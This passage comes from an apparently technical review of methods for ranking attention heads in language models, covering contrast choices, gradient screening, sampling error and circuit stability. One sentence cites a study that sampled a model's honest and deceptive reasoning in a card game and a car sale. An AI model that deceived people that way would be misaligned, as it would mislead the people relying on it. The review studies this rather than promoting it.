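The largest advantage is on HaluEval-Sum, but the score of 35.22 there is probably a copying error. It is exactly the average of HICD's three TruthfulQA scores, while the other figures in that row appear to be averages of HaluEval-Sum's two accuracy measures. HICD's results on those two measures elsewhere in the paper are 27.15 and 27.25, which average 27.20. If 27.20 is correct, the heads chosen on RACE-Middle, which scored 27.31, did slightly better on HaluEval-Sum than the heads chosen on HaluEval-Sum itself.

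A task's own heads still give the best results in the other seven rows. Their lead over the best alternative is only about three questions out of 1,436 on RACE-Middle, and about 31 out of 1,036 on FACTOR's news texts. Part of this lead may come from tuning, since the paper doesn't report whether heads from other tasks got their own values of α and k.

On HellaSwag, heads selected on other tasks gave 42% to 88% of the gain, so much of HICD's benefit there is not specific to the task. On the FACTOR texts, heads selected on other tasks often made the model perform worse than it did originally, which is better evidence that the choice of heads matters.

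Jiang and colleagues argue that heads transfer better between tasks with similar rankings. Their example is OpenBookQA, whose ranking was relatively similar to those from RACE-Middle, TruthfulQA and HaluEval-Sum. But heads from these three tasks scored 0.526, 0.544 and 0.542 on OpenBookQA, and heads from FACTOR's news texts, whose ranking was less similar, also scored 0.542.

### Putting the contrast inside the loss

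*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) studies words that a model can translate correctly only by using the surrounding text. To translate "it" into German, for example, the model has to choose between "er", "sie" and "es" according to the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. The test sets contain several versions of each translation that differ in one word or phrase, and the model is scored as right if it gives the correct version the highest probability.

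They wanted to know which heads would improve the translation by attending more to the relevant word. Their direct test sets a head's attention weight on that word to 0.99, shares the rest among the other tokens in their original proportions, and measures the change in accuracy. They considered ten kinds of link between words, such as from the German pronoun to the noun it refers to. EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, which makes 13,440 combinations of head and link. Testing them all on one dataset would take 5,824 GPU hours.

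To find promising combinations faster, they use the loss

L = max(0, μ − P(correct) + P(wrong))

where P(wrong) is the probability of the likeliest wrong word and μ is a margin by which the correct word has to win. They set μ to zero, so the loss is zero whenever the model is right. If the correct word has a probability of 0.3 and the likeliest wrong word 0.5, the loss is 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the loss and its gradients are zero, and the example has no influence on the ranking.

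Maka and colleagues take the gradient of this loss with respect to the attention weight, reverse its sign and average it over the dataset. A positive result means attending more to the relevant word should help on the sentences the model gets wrong. Unlike HICD, the method takes no absolute values, so it keeps the direction of the effect.

It also doesn't multiply the gradient by the attention weight, which suits the question. Multiplying would estimate the effect of removing the link, so a head that currently ignores the noun would score near zero even if attending to it would help a great deal. The scores therefore rank heads by possible improvement, and a head that already does its job well on every sentence won't necessarily rank high.

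### How well the gradients match direct changes

Maka and colleagues compared several losses on two sizes of EuroLLM and on small Qwen and Gemma models. They used ContraPro's 12,000 examples of German pronouns, a similar French set of 14,000, and a German set about verbs that English leaves out. For EuroLLM 9B they tested only a few kinds of link. They counted a combination of head and link as a real improvement if changing it raised accuracy above the original model's 99% confidence interval. They calculated the average precision of each ranking, which is 1 if all the real improvements come first.

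| Model and dataset | Ordinary loss for the correct word | P(wrong) − P(correct) | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, five earlier sentences | 0.005 | 0.423 | 0.536 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, one earlier sentence | 0.004 | 0.509 | 0.571 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | 0.001 | 0.370 | 0.561 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.020 | 0.513 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.012 | 0.616 | 0.680 |
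| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German verbs | 0.356 | 0.497 | 0.483 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.036 | 0.376 | 0.451 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary loss comes from including the wrong word. Restricting the loss to the model's mistakes usually adds a smaller improvement. It makes sense that this helps, because accuracy can only rise on sentences the model currently gets wrong. The ordinary loss in this comparison keeps the sign of the gradient, so the experiment doesn't directly test the importance score.

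The agreement is much weaker across all combinations of head and link. In six tests on the EuroLLM and Qwen models, the correlation between the gradient and the change in accuracy was 0.05 to 0.42. Among combinations that raised accuracy, it was 0.62 to 0.88. Maka and colleagues suggest that accuracy may fall because the head has stopped attending to another necessary word, which the gradient for one link doesn't capture. The higher correlations don't make the gradient a reliable substitute for the test, because nobody knows in advance which combinations will raise accuracy.

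For three heads, Maka and colleagues recalculated the gradients as they moved the attention weight from 0.01 to 0.99. The average gradient changed steadily, but on individual sentences the gradient often went up and down and even changed sign. The gradient at the current weight can therefore have the wrong sign for the effect of a large change on a particular sentence. They use gradients only to shortlist the top 3% of combinations, then test these directly. For EuroLLM 9B on ContraPro, this takes 175 GPU hours instead of 5,824.

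With this saving, the study covered 50 combinations of model, target language and type of ambiguity. Some heads improved accuracy for several kinds of link, across languages and types of ambiguity. Others attended strongly to the relevant word, but raising or lowering their attention had no significant effect. Other heads may provide the same information, although the study didn't test this by changing several heads together.

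They also trained four combinations in EuroLLM 1.7B to attend more to the chosen word. One gained 2.7 percentage points on ContraPro, nearly as much as the 2.8 from setting the weight by hand. Another gained only 1.0 point, compared with 3.6 by hand. General translation quality stayed about the same, with a slight decline on one measure.

Finally, Maka and colleagues checked the method on the task of choosing between two names. EuroLLM 1.7B was right 99.9% of the time, so they based the loss on the logit difference instead of the margin, which would have given a loss of zero on almost every example. The gradients had a correlation of 0.67 with the measured changes, and the top 3% of the ranking included the 37 largest improvements.

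The largest improvement, an increase of more than 57% in the logit difference, came from making one head attend to the wrong name. The gradient and the direct test both show that more attention to that name helps the right answer, but not how. The head may lower the logit of whichever name it attends to, as the Negative Name Movers do in GPT-2 small.

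## How does the choice of contrast change which heads are found?

In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, a head can matter because it signals that a name comes next, finds the names, or helps to reject the repeated one. Each contrast ranks heads by some of these roles and leaves out the others, so two researchers can use different contrasts on the same prompt and find different heads without either making a mistake.

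### Four comparisons

A contrast can enter the attribution patching formula, Σᵢ (A′(i) − A(i)) · ∂M/∂A(i), in two places. Comparing "Mary" with another answer, or with all competing tokens together, changes M, the quantity to explain. Comparing the prompt with another prompt changes A′, the replacement output. Researchers can also compute a separate score on inputs where the behaviour is absent, such as ordinary prose or another task, and subtract it from the original score.

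| Comparison | Question | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer to the same prompt | Which heads favour "Mary" over "John"? | Effects that raise both names equally |
| All competing tokens together | Which heads favour "Mary" over everything else? | Effects that raise every token equally |
| Another prompt | Which heads carry information that differs between the prompts? | Outputs that are the same on both prompts |
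| A position or task without the behaviour | Which heads matter more here than there? | Effects that are equally strong in both places |

Which heads are found depends heavily on the other prompt. If "Alice" replaces "Mary", "John" is still the repeated name and the answer is still the name that comes first. The Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition Heads can function the same way on both prompts, so the contrast should mostly leave them out. It still finds the Name Movers, because they copy a different name on each prompt.

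If the second "John" becomes "Mary", both names are still present but the answer is now "John". The heads that detect the repeated name and pass that information on give different outputs for the two prompts, so they reappear among the heads found. Heads that only register the grammar still drop out. Using an unrelated sentence as the contrast removes little beyond what the model does in almost any text. Even the heads that signal that a name is coming differ between the prompts, although a logit difference between two names would still cancel their effect.

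Subtracting complete scores gives a different result from replacing outputs. Suppose a Name Mover has an importance score of 0.5 on both the "Mary" and "Alice" prompts, with the correct name as the target in each. The difference is zero because the head matters equally on both. But inserting its output from one prompt into the other would have a large effect, because the output carries the wrong name. Subtracting the scores of two very similar prompts therefore removes any head that does the same job on different content, even if the researcher wants to find such heads.

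### Two corrupted prompts in GPT-2

Zhang and Nanda tested the effect of the corrupted prompt in 2023, using activation patching on GPT-2 small. They counted a head as found if its effect was two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With the logit difference as the measure, two ways of corrupting the same sentences gave these results:

| Change to the prompt | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
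|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| "Mary" and the first "John" become random names | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |

The two lists of helpful heads have only L9H9 in common. The list from changing the second name contains three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, an induction head and one Name Mover. The list from using random names contains all three Name Movers and no other heads.

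This is probably because random names remove "Mary" from the corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head may send the Name Movers to the right position, but they would copy the random name there. Only a head that carries "Mary" itself can restore the answer. When the second "John" becomes "Mary", both names are available, and one S-Inhibition Head can redirect several Name Movers at once. A few heads with large effects can also widen the spread of effects, which raises the cut-off and can exclude a moderately important head. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn.

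Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing a token with adding random noise to its vector, a common method at the time. In the intact model, the Name Movers put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they split it between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' output recovered the whole logit difference after a token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. With noise, one head that normally helps detect the repeated name appeared to hurt. Using noise may therefore mean comparing a working model with a partly broken one, although Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

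The difference between noise and token replacement isn't consistent enough to correct for. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

The heads found also depend on the measure. Probability can miss heads that work against the answer. After the second "John" became "Mary", the original answer had a probability of only 0.03. The negative head L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the cut-off of 0.027, so the head was missed using probability but found using the logit difference.

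### One code against all the others

The comparison with all competing tokens suits tasks with many possible answers. Saha Roy gave Qwen3-14B a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes and asked it to pick the ones that applied to a patient. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. Saha Roy measures the choice by its margin:

margin = z(target) − log Σᵥ exp z(v), summed over the competitors v

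For the first letter, which indicates a broad clinical area, the competitors are the other letters in the list. For a later character, they are the characters that could lead to another valid code. When the model has already mentioned a similar code, such as N18.1, Saha Roy also compares the "9" with the "1" alone, which makes the margin an ordinary logit difference.

The derivative of the margin with respect to a head's gate is the target's advantage over these competitors. It omits the factor 1 − p(y), which shrinks the loss-based score when the model is confident. Omitting this factor is useful here because the median margin for first letters was 6.02, or odds of about 400 to 1.

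A head's importance, I, is the amount by which mean ablation lowers the margin, using the head's average over the document. The ranking depends strongly on the kind of choice. These are the ranks of four heads out of 1,600, after the subtraction of a neutral baseline:

| Head | First letter | Later characters | Similar codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L39H38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L26H36 | 3 | 29 | 28 |
| L39H12 | 1,580 | 8 | 6 |
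| L30H11 | 1,500 | 1,588 | 2 |

L30H11 ranks almost last with the first-letter contrast but second with the similar-code contrast. When the model chooses between similar codes, the head puts 0.33 of its attention on earlier mentions of the rejected code, compared with 0.02 for random heads. Blocking that attention removes the head's effect on the choice.

The change in rank doesn't come from the competitor alone. The model has already written "N18" when it chooses between "1" and "9", so the heads that pick the clinical area may no longer affect the choice. The similar code also isn't always an alternative that the model considered. Of the 181 cases Saha Roy checked, the model had weighed and rejected it in 35%, while in 55% it was just a neighbouring entry that the model had mentioned while going through the list.

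### A baseline where nothing is decided

A comparison with all competitors still leaves heads that affect letters in general. Saha Roy's test in ordinary prose, with its 309 positive and 282 negative heads, shows how common they are. It used 20 positions per document, at least eight tokens from any code, with a random letter as the target. Saha Roy subtracts each head's average importance at these neutral positions:

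I_c = I − I_NULL

As a check, Saha Roy subtracted the scores at one half of the neutral positions from those at the other half, and no head remained significant. This shows that the procedure doesn't produce false positives when the two sets of positions are alike, but it leaves open whether a generic effect has the same size, or even the same sign, at a real choice.

Subtracting the neutral baseline can make a head that sharpens all of the model's preferences look more specific to the choice than it is. Suppose a head doubles every difference between the logits of two letters. At a real choice with a margin of 6, removing the head lowers the margin to 3, so I is +3. At a neutral position, the random target letter is usually unlikely. If its margin is −5, removing the head raises it to −2.5, so I_NULL is −2.5 and the subtraction gives 5.5. Using the letter the model prefers at the neutral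 position as the target would avoid this sign reversal. The baseline also matches later characters less closely, because its targets are all letters and most later characters are digits.

Subtracting the baseline made little difference to the top of the first-letter ranking. The ten highest heads kept their ranks, and only one of the 40 highest heads for first letters was also among the 40 highest at neutral positions. After the subtraction, 429 heads still had a significant positive effect on first letters and 546 had a significant negative one. With this much data, significance is a weak criterion for selecting heads. Effect size is more informative, and 92 heads made up 80% of the total positive effect.

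### Separating the gradient screen from exact effects

For similar codes, Saha Roy took the highest-ranked heads from the gradient screen and patched their outputs into another patient's document, at a point where the model chose a different character. Patching the top three heads restored 0.05 of the original choice and patching the top eight restored 0.69, while random sets of the same sizes restored nothing. Ablating the top three and top eight heads in the original document removed 0.26 and 0.63 of the margin, respectively.

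Saha Roy also ablated 56 leading heads one at a time. The effects in this table are decreases in the margin before subtracting the baseline, while the ranks are calculated after subtracting it.

| Head | Rank by gradient | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L39H38 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| L30H11 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| L39H29 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| L39H12 | 6 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| L39H10 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

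The two heads with the largest exact effects, L39H12 and L39H10, are in the top eight but not the top three. L38H22, in eighth place, had an exact effect of almost zero. This poor ordering probably explains part of the rise in restoration from 0.05 to 0.69, but not necessarily all of it. For first letters, where the ranking already used exact effects for the leading heads, restoration still rose from 0.16 with three heads to 0.67 with eight. Some heads may have much of their effect only in combination with others.

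A coding error also blocked the screen's gradient through later attention layers, so the screen missed effects that pass through other heads. On ten first-letter choices in one document, the correlation with exact effects was 0.36 with the error and 0.84 without it. The error can't explain the low estimate for L39H12, because that head is in the last layer and has no later attention heads to act through. Curvature in the final steps of the model is a more likely cause. When Saha Roy corrected the screen and reran it on 50 documents, seven of the top eight heads for similar codes stayed the same.

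The shares of a choice that a set of heads removes or restores are all measured exactly. The first-letter ranking and the counts at neutral positions combine exact ablations of the leading heads with gradient estimates for the others. The ranking for later characters and the original ranking for similar codes use only gradient estimates.

### Heads for one language and heads for all

Another task can also serve as the baseline. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for heads that matter for particular languages by scoring every head on Wikipedia text in each language. Their score, LAHIS, counts an example only if strengthening the head would lower the loss:

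LAHIS = average over texts x of |m · ∂L/∂m| when ∂L/∂m is negative, and 0 otherwise

Here m is the gate on the head. At m = 1, each term is the size of the signed score s when s is negative, which equals (|s| − s)/2. The average is therefore

LAHIS = ½ (importance score − average signed score)

So LAHIS only partly accounts for whether a head helps or hurts. In the earlier example, head P, which helps and hurts equally often, gets 0.2, while head Q, which always helps a little, gets 0.1. On text similar to the training data, average signed scores should be near zero, so LAHIS should be close to half the importance score and rank the heads in much the same way.

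Liu and colleagues contrast languages by comparing how heads rank in each one. They call a head language-general if it ranks near the top for every language. For each language, they then take the top 2% of heads, remove the general ones and call the rest language-specific. Comparing ranks has an advantage over subtracting scores because the model's loss differs between languages, and this alone may change the scale of the scores.

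But the boundary between general and language-specific heads is partly arbitrary. The cutoff for "near the top" was the top 4% of heads in Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model with 1,024 heads, and the top 19% in Llama-3.2-3B. A head that ranks high in nine of ten languages isn't general under this rule, and can count as specific to each of the nine.

Disabling the general heads lowered the average quality score of summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Disabling the same number of random heads changed the score by less than one point. The specific heads also mattered more than random ones. For Chinese text in Aya, disabling the Chinese heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 8.66 to 14.1, while disabling random heads raised it to 8.94.

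The comparison with random heads shows only that the chosen heads matter, which we would expect of any heads with high scores. To test whether the heads are specific to a language, Liu and colleagues disabled each language's heads and measured perplexity in that language and all the others. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when its own heads were disabled. Mistral-7B also summarised Vietnamese articles in Vietnamese only 35% of the time, often using English instead. With a small set of English heads disabled, it used Vietnamese every time. Since the articles and instructions were in Vietnamese, these heads seem to promote English output as well as help the model process English text.

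### Choosing a foil

The choice of foil determines how much of a mechanism the signed contrast can show. The table gives invented effects of three heads on the logits of four possible next words after "John gave a drink to". "Alice" doesn't occur in the sentence.

| Head | Effect on "Mary", "John", "Alice", "the" | D with "the" as foil | D with "Alice" | D with "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all names | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
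| Raises names in the sentence | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Raises the name that isn't repeated | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With "the" as the foil, all three heads look equally relevant, because the words differ in grammatical category and any head that promotes names scores well. With "John" as the foil, only the head that distinguishes between the two names scores well. But the procedure in GPT-2 small also includes finding the names, and a head that raises both equally gets a D of zero, so a close foil can hide a necessary step of the mechanism. Computing D for several foils shows at which ones each head's score falls to zero, and all the values can come from the same forward pass. A head with a large D against "Alice" and none against "John" separates the two names in the sentence from other names but doesn't distinguish between those two.

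The effect of name frequency is harder to notice. Suppose a head raises the logits of common names in every context, adding 1.0 for "Mary" and 0.2 for a rare name. With "Mary" as the target and the rare name as the foil, D is 0.8 on every prompt, even though the head uses no information from the sentence. Adding more prompts with the same target and foil doesn't remove this effect. If each name is the target as often as it is the foil, the effects of +0.8 and −0.8 cancel in a signed average, but not in an average of absolute values.

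For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts that come close to this design. In one pair, the prompts ask which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are in, so each answer is a natural foil for the other. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, and each serves in turn as the clean prompt. Answers of equal length also avoid the distortion from averaging the loss over tokens.

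For some behaviours, no single word can serve as the foil. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied deception in settings such as a card game and a used-car sale. They sampled a model's reasoning repeatedly from the same starting situation until they had one honest and one deceptive version. Both versions have the same incentives and hidden information, so a difference between them can't come from the situation. The wording can still differ in many ways unrelated to deception, and a contrast between the two texts would pick up those differences too.

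## How much does the ranking depend on the dataset?

An importance score is an average over examples that a researcher chose, so it measures a head's importance on that particular dataset. Another sample of the same size from the same distribution would give a slightly different ranking because of sampling error. The ranking can also change with the wording of the prompts and with the task. If the model solves some examples with one set of heads and some with another, the ranking also depends on how many of each the dataset contains. Collecting more data from the same distribution reduces only the sampling error.

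### Sampling error

The standard error of a head's score is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the absolute signed score across prompts and n is the number of prompts. Suppose two heads have true scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and each head's σ equals its score. If their errors are independent, a ranking based on 100 prompts puts the two heads in the wrong order about 23% of the time, and one based on 1,000 prompts does so about 1% of the time.

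A σ of roughly this size is realistic. If a head's signed scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero, σ is about 0.76 times the importance score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the spread for edges in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half the mean, while for attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. These figures use signed effects, so opposite effects cancel in the mean and the relative spread grows. The importance score avoids this cancellation, so its relative error may be smaller.

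Méloux and colleagues then tested how much this noise changes the final circuit. They used the bootstrap, which builds a new dataset by drawing examples from the original with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They built 100 datasets this way, found a circuit for each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The models were GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the right name, completing a date range, and making a verb agree with its subject.

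The average index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index was 1 for verbs in GPT-2 small but only 0.33 for date ranges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Some of these circuits are so small that one differing edge lowers the index a lot. If two circuits have seven edges each and share six of them, the index is 0.75.

### Wording and settings

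One would expect new wording to change the circuits more than resampling does, but Méloux and colleagues found the opposite. These are the averages over the five combinations of model and task for which they list all three tests:

| Change to the dataset | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the original examples | 0.43 |
| New examples from a generator | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

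They conclude that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new sample of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. The quality of the circuits also differed greatly. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from new examples disagreed on 15%. Something besides the resampling probably differed between the tests, perhaps the size or source of the datasets, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether wording matters less than sampling.

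The method's settings can change the result even when the data stay the same. For date ranges in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version that summed each edge's scores over the examples and replaced outputs with their averages selected 28 edges. Another version that took the median score and replaced outputs with those from another prompt selected 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this test gives no reason to prefer either.

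In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues combined many such choices and found 330 circuits for the date task. Of the model's 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only a few appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Circuits can therefore share a stable core even when they overlap poorly as a whole.

### When different heads solve different examples

Suppose half the questions in a dataset have their answers in an accompanying document, and the model has to answer the other half from memory. One head copies from the document, another recalls facts, and a third is mildly active on every question. The table gives invented importance scores.

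| Head | Document questions | Memory questions | Average, half of each | Average, 80% document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from the document | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Recalls facts | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mildly active everywhere | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mildly active head ranks first when the dataset has equal numbers of each type of question, even though it is not the most important head on any question. If document questions make up more than 62.5% of the data, the copying head overtakes it, although the model is the same.

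More data doesn't help here. With 1,000 questions, the copying head's average of 0.20 has a standard error of only 0.006, so nearly every bootstrap sample would put the mildly active head first and the ranking would look very stable. A median would be worse than an average, because any head that matters on fewer than half of the examples and scores zero on the rest has a median of zero.

The problem is visible in the scores for individual examples. The copying head and the recall head never both score high on the same question, so their scores have a correlation of −1. Researchers can look for such groups before averaging, or count how often each head ranks near the top on a single example.

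### One model on fourteen tasks

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues compared rankings across tasks by scoring all the heads of OPT-66B on 14 datasets, which covered skills such as answering science questions, common sense and reading comprehension. For each dataset, they used prompts with zero, one or five solved examples. They also averaged the scores over the datasets to get a pooled ranking.

Deleting up to about 70% of the heads, starting with the lowest-scoring, did not change average accuracy much. On two tasks, accuracy without solved examples rose when 70% were deleted. The rankings for every pair of tasks had a statistically significant positive correlation, but with 4,608 heads, even a weak correlation is significant. COPA and Winogrande, which test common sense, each had their weakest correlation, 0.13, with ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task with long texts.

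Yet ReCoRD's top 30% of heads shared 71% with COPA's and 76% with Winogrande's, compared with 30% expected by chance. These overlaps are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.13. If the top groups overlapped this much and the order of heads were random within the top group and within the rest, the correlations would be about 0.37 and 0.41. A correlation of 0.13 would require nearly opposite orders within these groups. It seems more likely that the published correlations and overlaps describe different rankings.

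Pruning gives more direct evidence. Deleting half of the heads hardly affected accuracy on COPA or Winogrande, even when Bansal and colleagues used the ranking from ReCoRD. Deleting 70% with that ranking sharply reduced accuracy, but this difference faded with five solved examples in the prompt. The rankings from different tasks therefore seem to overlap on many of the heads the model can do without, and to differ more on which of the others to keep.

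The pooled ranking also transferred to one of two tasks that were not used to compute it. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, accuracy after pruning was within one or two percentage points of the result with MathQA's own ranking. The pooled ranking did less well on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. On ReCoRD, at 70% pruning, it did better than ReCoRD's own ranking, possibly because averaging over 14 tasks removed some noise.

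Changing only the number of solved examples in the prompt also changed the ranking for a given task. The average correlation was 0.39 between prompts with none and one, 0.37 between none and five, and 0.41 between one and five. Whether these are low depends on how well two rankings agree when nothing has changed except the sample. If sampling errors are independent, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

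where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated rankings under each condition. With an r of 0.5 for both, an observed correlation of 0.4 would mean a true correlation of 0.8. With an r of 0.95, it would mean 0.42. Bansal and colleagues don't report these repeated rankings, so the effect of the prompt format could be large or small.

### Removing the heads that matter most for another task

Pruning the lowest-ranked heads shows which heads a task can do without. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed the highest-ranked heads instead. They trained one BERT model on five tasks together and ranked its heads by importance separately for each task. They then removed the top 30% of heads for one task and measured how much performance dropped on all five.

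For each task, they compare the damage from removing its own heads with the damage from removing those of the other tasks:

dissociation = average share of performance kept without other tasks' heads − share kept without its own heads

A positive value means that a task suffers more from losing its own heads. These are the accuracies for BERT, in percent, with the dissociation in the last column:

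| Task | Intact | Random heads removed | Other tasks' top heads removed | Own top heads removed | Dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 83.9 | 80.7 | 59.3–69.5 | 58.2 | 7.3 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 87.6 | 85.4 | 71.0–77.4 | 69.4 | 5.3 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 90.3 | 85.1 | 60.8–74.0 | 57.5 | 9.8 |
| News topic (AG News) | 94.5 | 93.7 | 86.5–92.0 | 80.0 | 11.1 |
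| Sentiment of a film review (SST-2) | 92.1 | 91.2 | 85.1–86.4 | 82.5 | 3.3 |

(The published table swaps the dissociation values for QNLI and AG News. The values here follow from the accuracies.)

Each task loses the most accuracy when its own top heads are removed, so the rankings are partly task-specific. But removing another task's top heads causes most of the same loss. QNLI loses 32.8 points without its own heads, 28.9 without MNLI's, and only 5.2 without a random set. The top heads for any two tasks overlap by 58% to 84%. The average dissociation is about 7.3%, below the 10% that Li and colleagues require for distinct specialisation. This measure may understate the difference for QNLI, because guessing between its two answers would give about 50% accuracy, which leaves little room for a further drop. HICD's transfer results had a similar mix of shared and task-specific benefits.

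Li and colleagues also trained models on pairs of tasks and found lower dissociation between more similar tasks. The content of the tasks seems to matter more than the number of sentences in the prompt. Dissociation averaged 12.7% when one task used single sentences and the other used pairs, and only 3.0% when both used the same format. But when they separated format from task by turning the news dataset into a task with two inputs, in which the model judges whether two news items have the same topic, its dissociation from QNLI barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.6%.

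As a control, they trained only the output layers and left the rest of BERT unchanged. Average dissociation over the ten pairs was 6.3 percentage points lower, so much of the specialisation developed while BERT was learning these tasks. A model without such training might be less specialised.

### What a stability guarantee covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee that small changes to a dataset won't change which components a method selects. They randomly delete examples, run an existing method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if more than a set share of the runs select it. If the runs are too divided on a component, the procedure abstains and leaves it out.

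Their settings for image models show how the guarantee works. Each run deletes each image with a probability of 60%, and a component needs the support of 95% of the runs. Suppose someone replaces one image. In 60% of the runs, the random deletion removes that image anyway, so the result is the same as before. At most 40% of the runs can change their vote, which leaves the component with at least 55%. For r changes, where p is the probability of deletion and τ the required share of runs, a majority remains if

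pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

The researcher therefore sets r by choosing p and τ. In the image settings r is 1, and in the language tasks, which use GPT-2 small, it is between 8 and 59. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence for any combination of up to r added, deleted or replaced examples.

The theorem states that a certified decision stays the same after the changes, but the proof establishes only the slightly weaker claim that most runs would still agree with it. A component whose agreement across runs falls from 95% to 55% keeps its majority but no longer qualifies for the certified circuit.

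The largest values of r also leave the method with very little data. Anani and colleagues use 100 prompts per language task, and for two of the three tasks they delete each prompt with a probability of 99%. This leaves one prompt per run on average, and none in about 37% of runs. If an empty run selected nothing, no component could be selected in the required 85% to 95% of runs. The results for these two tasks therefore depend on how the code handles empty datasets.

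On the name task, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the uncertified method with 58% fewer edges. On a harder version with distracting clauses, they reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the uncertified method. However, the researchers chose the settings that gave the best accuracy in each test.

A guarantee for nine changes among 100 prompts doesn't cover a dataset with completely new wording, which could change all 100. If every prompt contains the same irrelevant cue, a component that responds to the cue can be perfectly stable. The guarantee also doesn't apply to retrained copies of the model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines that separate question by comparing heads across such copies.

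### Checks on an importance ranking

If researchers keep the signed score of every head on every example, they can do most of the useful checks without running the model again. For 1,000 examples and 1,600 heads, they need to store only 1.6 million numbers. Anani and colleagues similarly stored the scores for individual images, so their 1,000 repetitions took 2.4 times as long as a single run.

**Bootstrap intervals** are computed by drawing examples with replacement, recalculating each head's average absolute score, ranking the heads, and repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a head's ranks gives its interval, and the share of repetitions in which the head reaches the top 20 shows how secure its place there is. Each time an example is drawn, the scores of all the heads on it should be included, because a difficult prompt can raise many scores at once. *When Exact Token Importance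 Is Not Enough* (2026) resamples prompts and keeps the measurements for the two heads it studies together.

Prompts from the same template are not independent. If each template has m prompts whose scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent prompts. With 20 templates of 50 prompts each and a ρ of 0.2, that factor is 10.8, so the average over all 1,000 prompts is about as precise as an average over 93 independent ones. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole templates rather than individual prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, but no single threshold suits both a list of five heads and a list of 500.

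Split-half agreement is measured by dividing the examples at random, ranking the heads on each half, and comparing the two rankings. The correlation over all heads can be high because hundreds of unimportant heads score low on both halves, so the overlap among the top heads is more informative. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 1,600 would share 0.25 heads on average. Heads that rank at the top on one half do so partly by luck, so their scores on the other half give a fairer estimate of their importance. The agreement between halves is also the baseline for judging a correlation between two tasks or prompt formats.

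To test whether the ranking depends on the prompts' wording, we can rank the heads on two sets of templates with different wording, using the same number of prompts. The ranking depends on wording if the two lists agree much less than lists from a random split of the prompts. A random split alone can't reveal this, because both halves contain the same templates.

It helps to rank heads separately on the examples the model answers correctly and incorrectly. The loss gives little weight to confident correct answers, so a pooled ranking can mostly reflect the model's mistakes. But splitting examples this way can make signed averages misleading. Suppose a head randomly adds or subtracts 1 from the logit difference, and the rest of the model randomly adds or subtracts 0.5. The model is right exactly when the head adds 1, so the head's average effect is +1 on correct answers and −1 on incorrect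 ones. Its average over all examples is zero, because it carries no information about which answer is right.

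## What shows that a high-scoring head performs the function?

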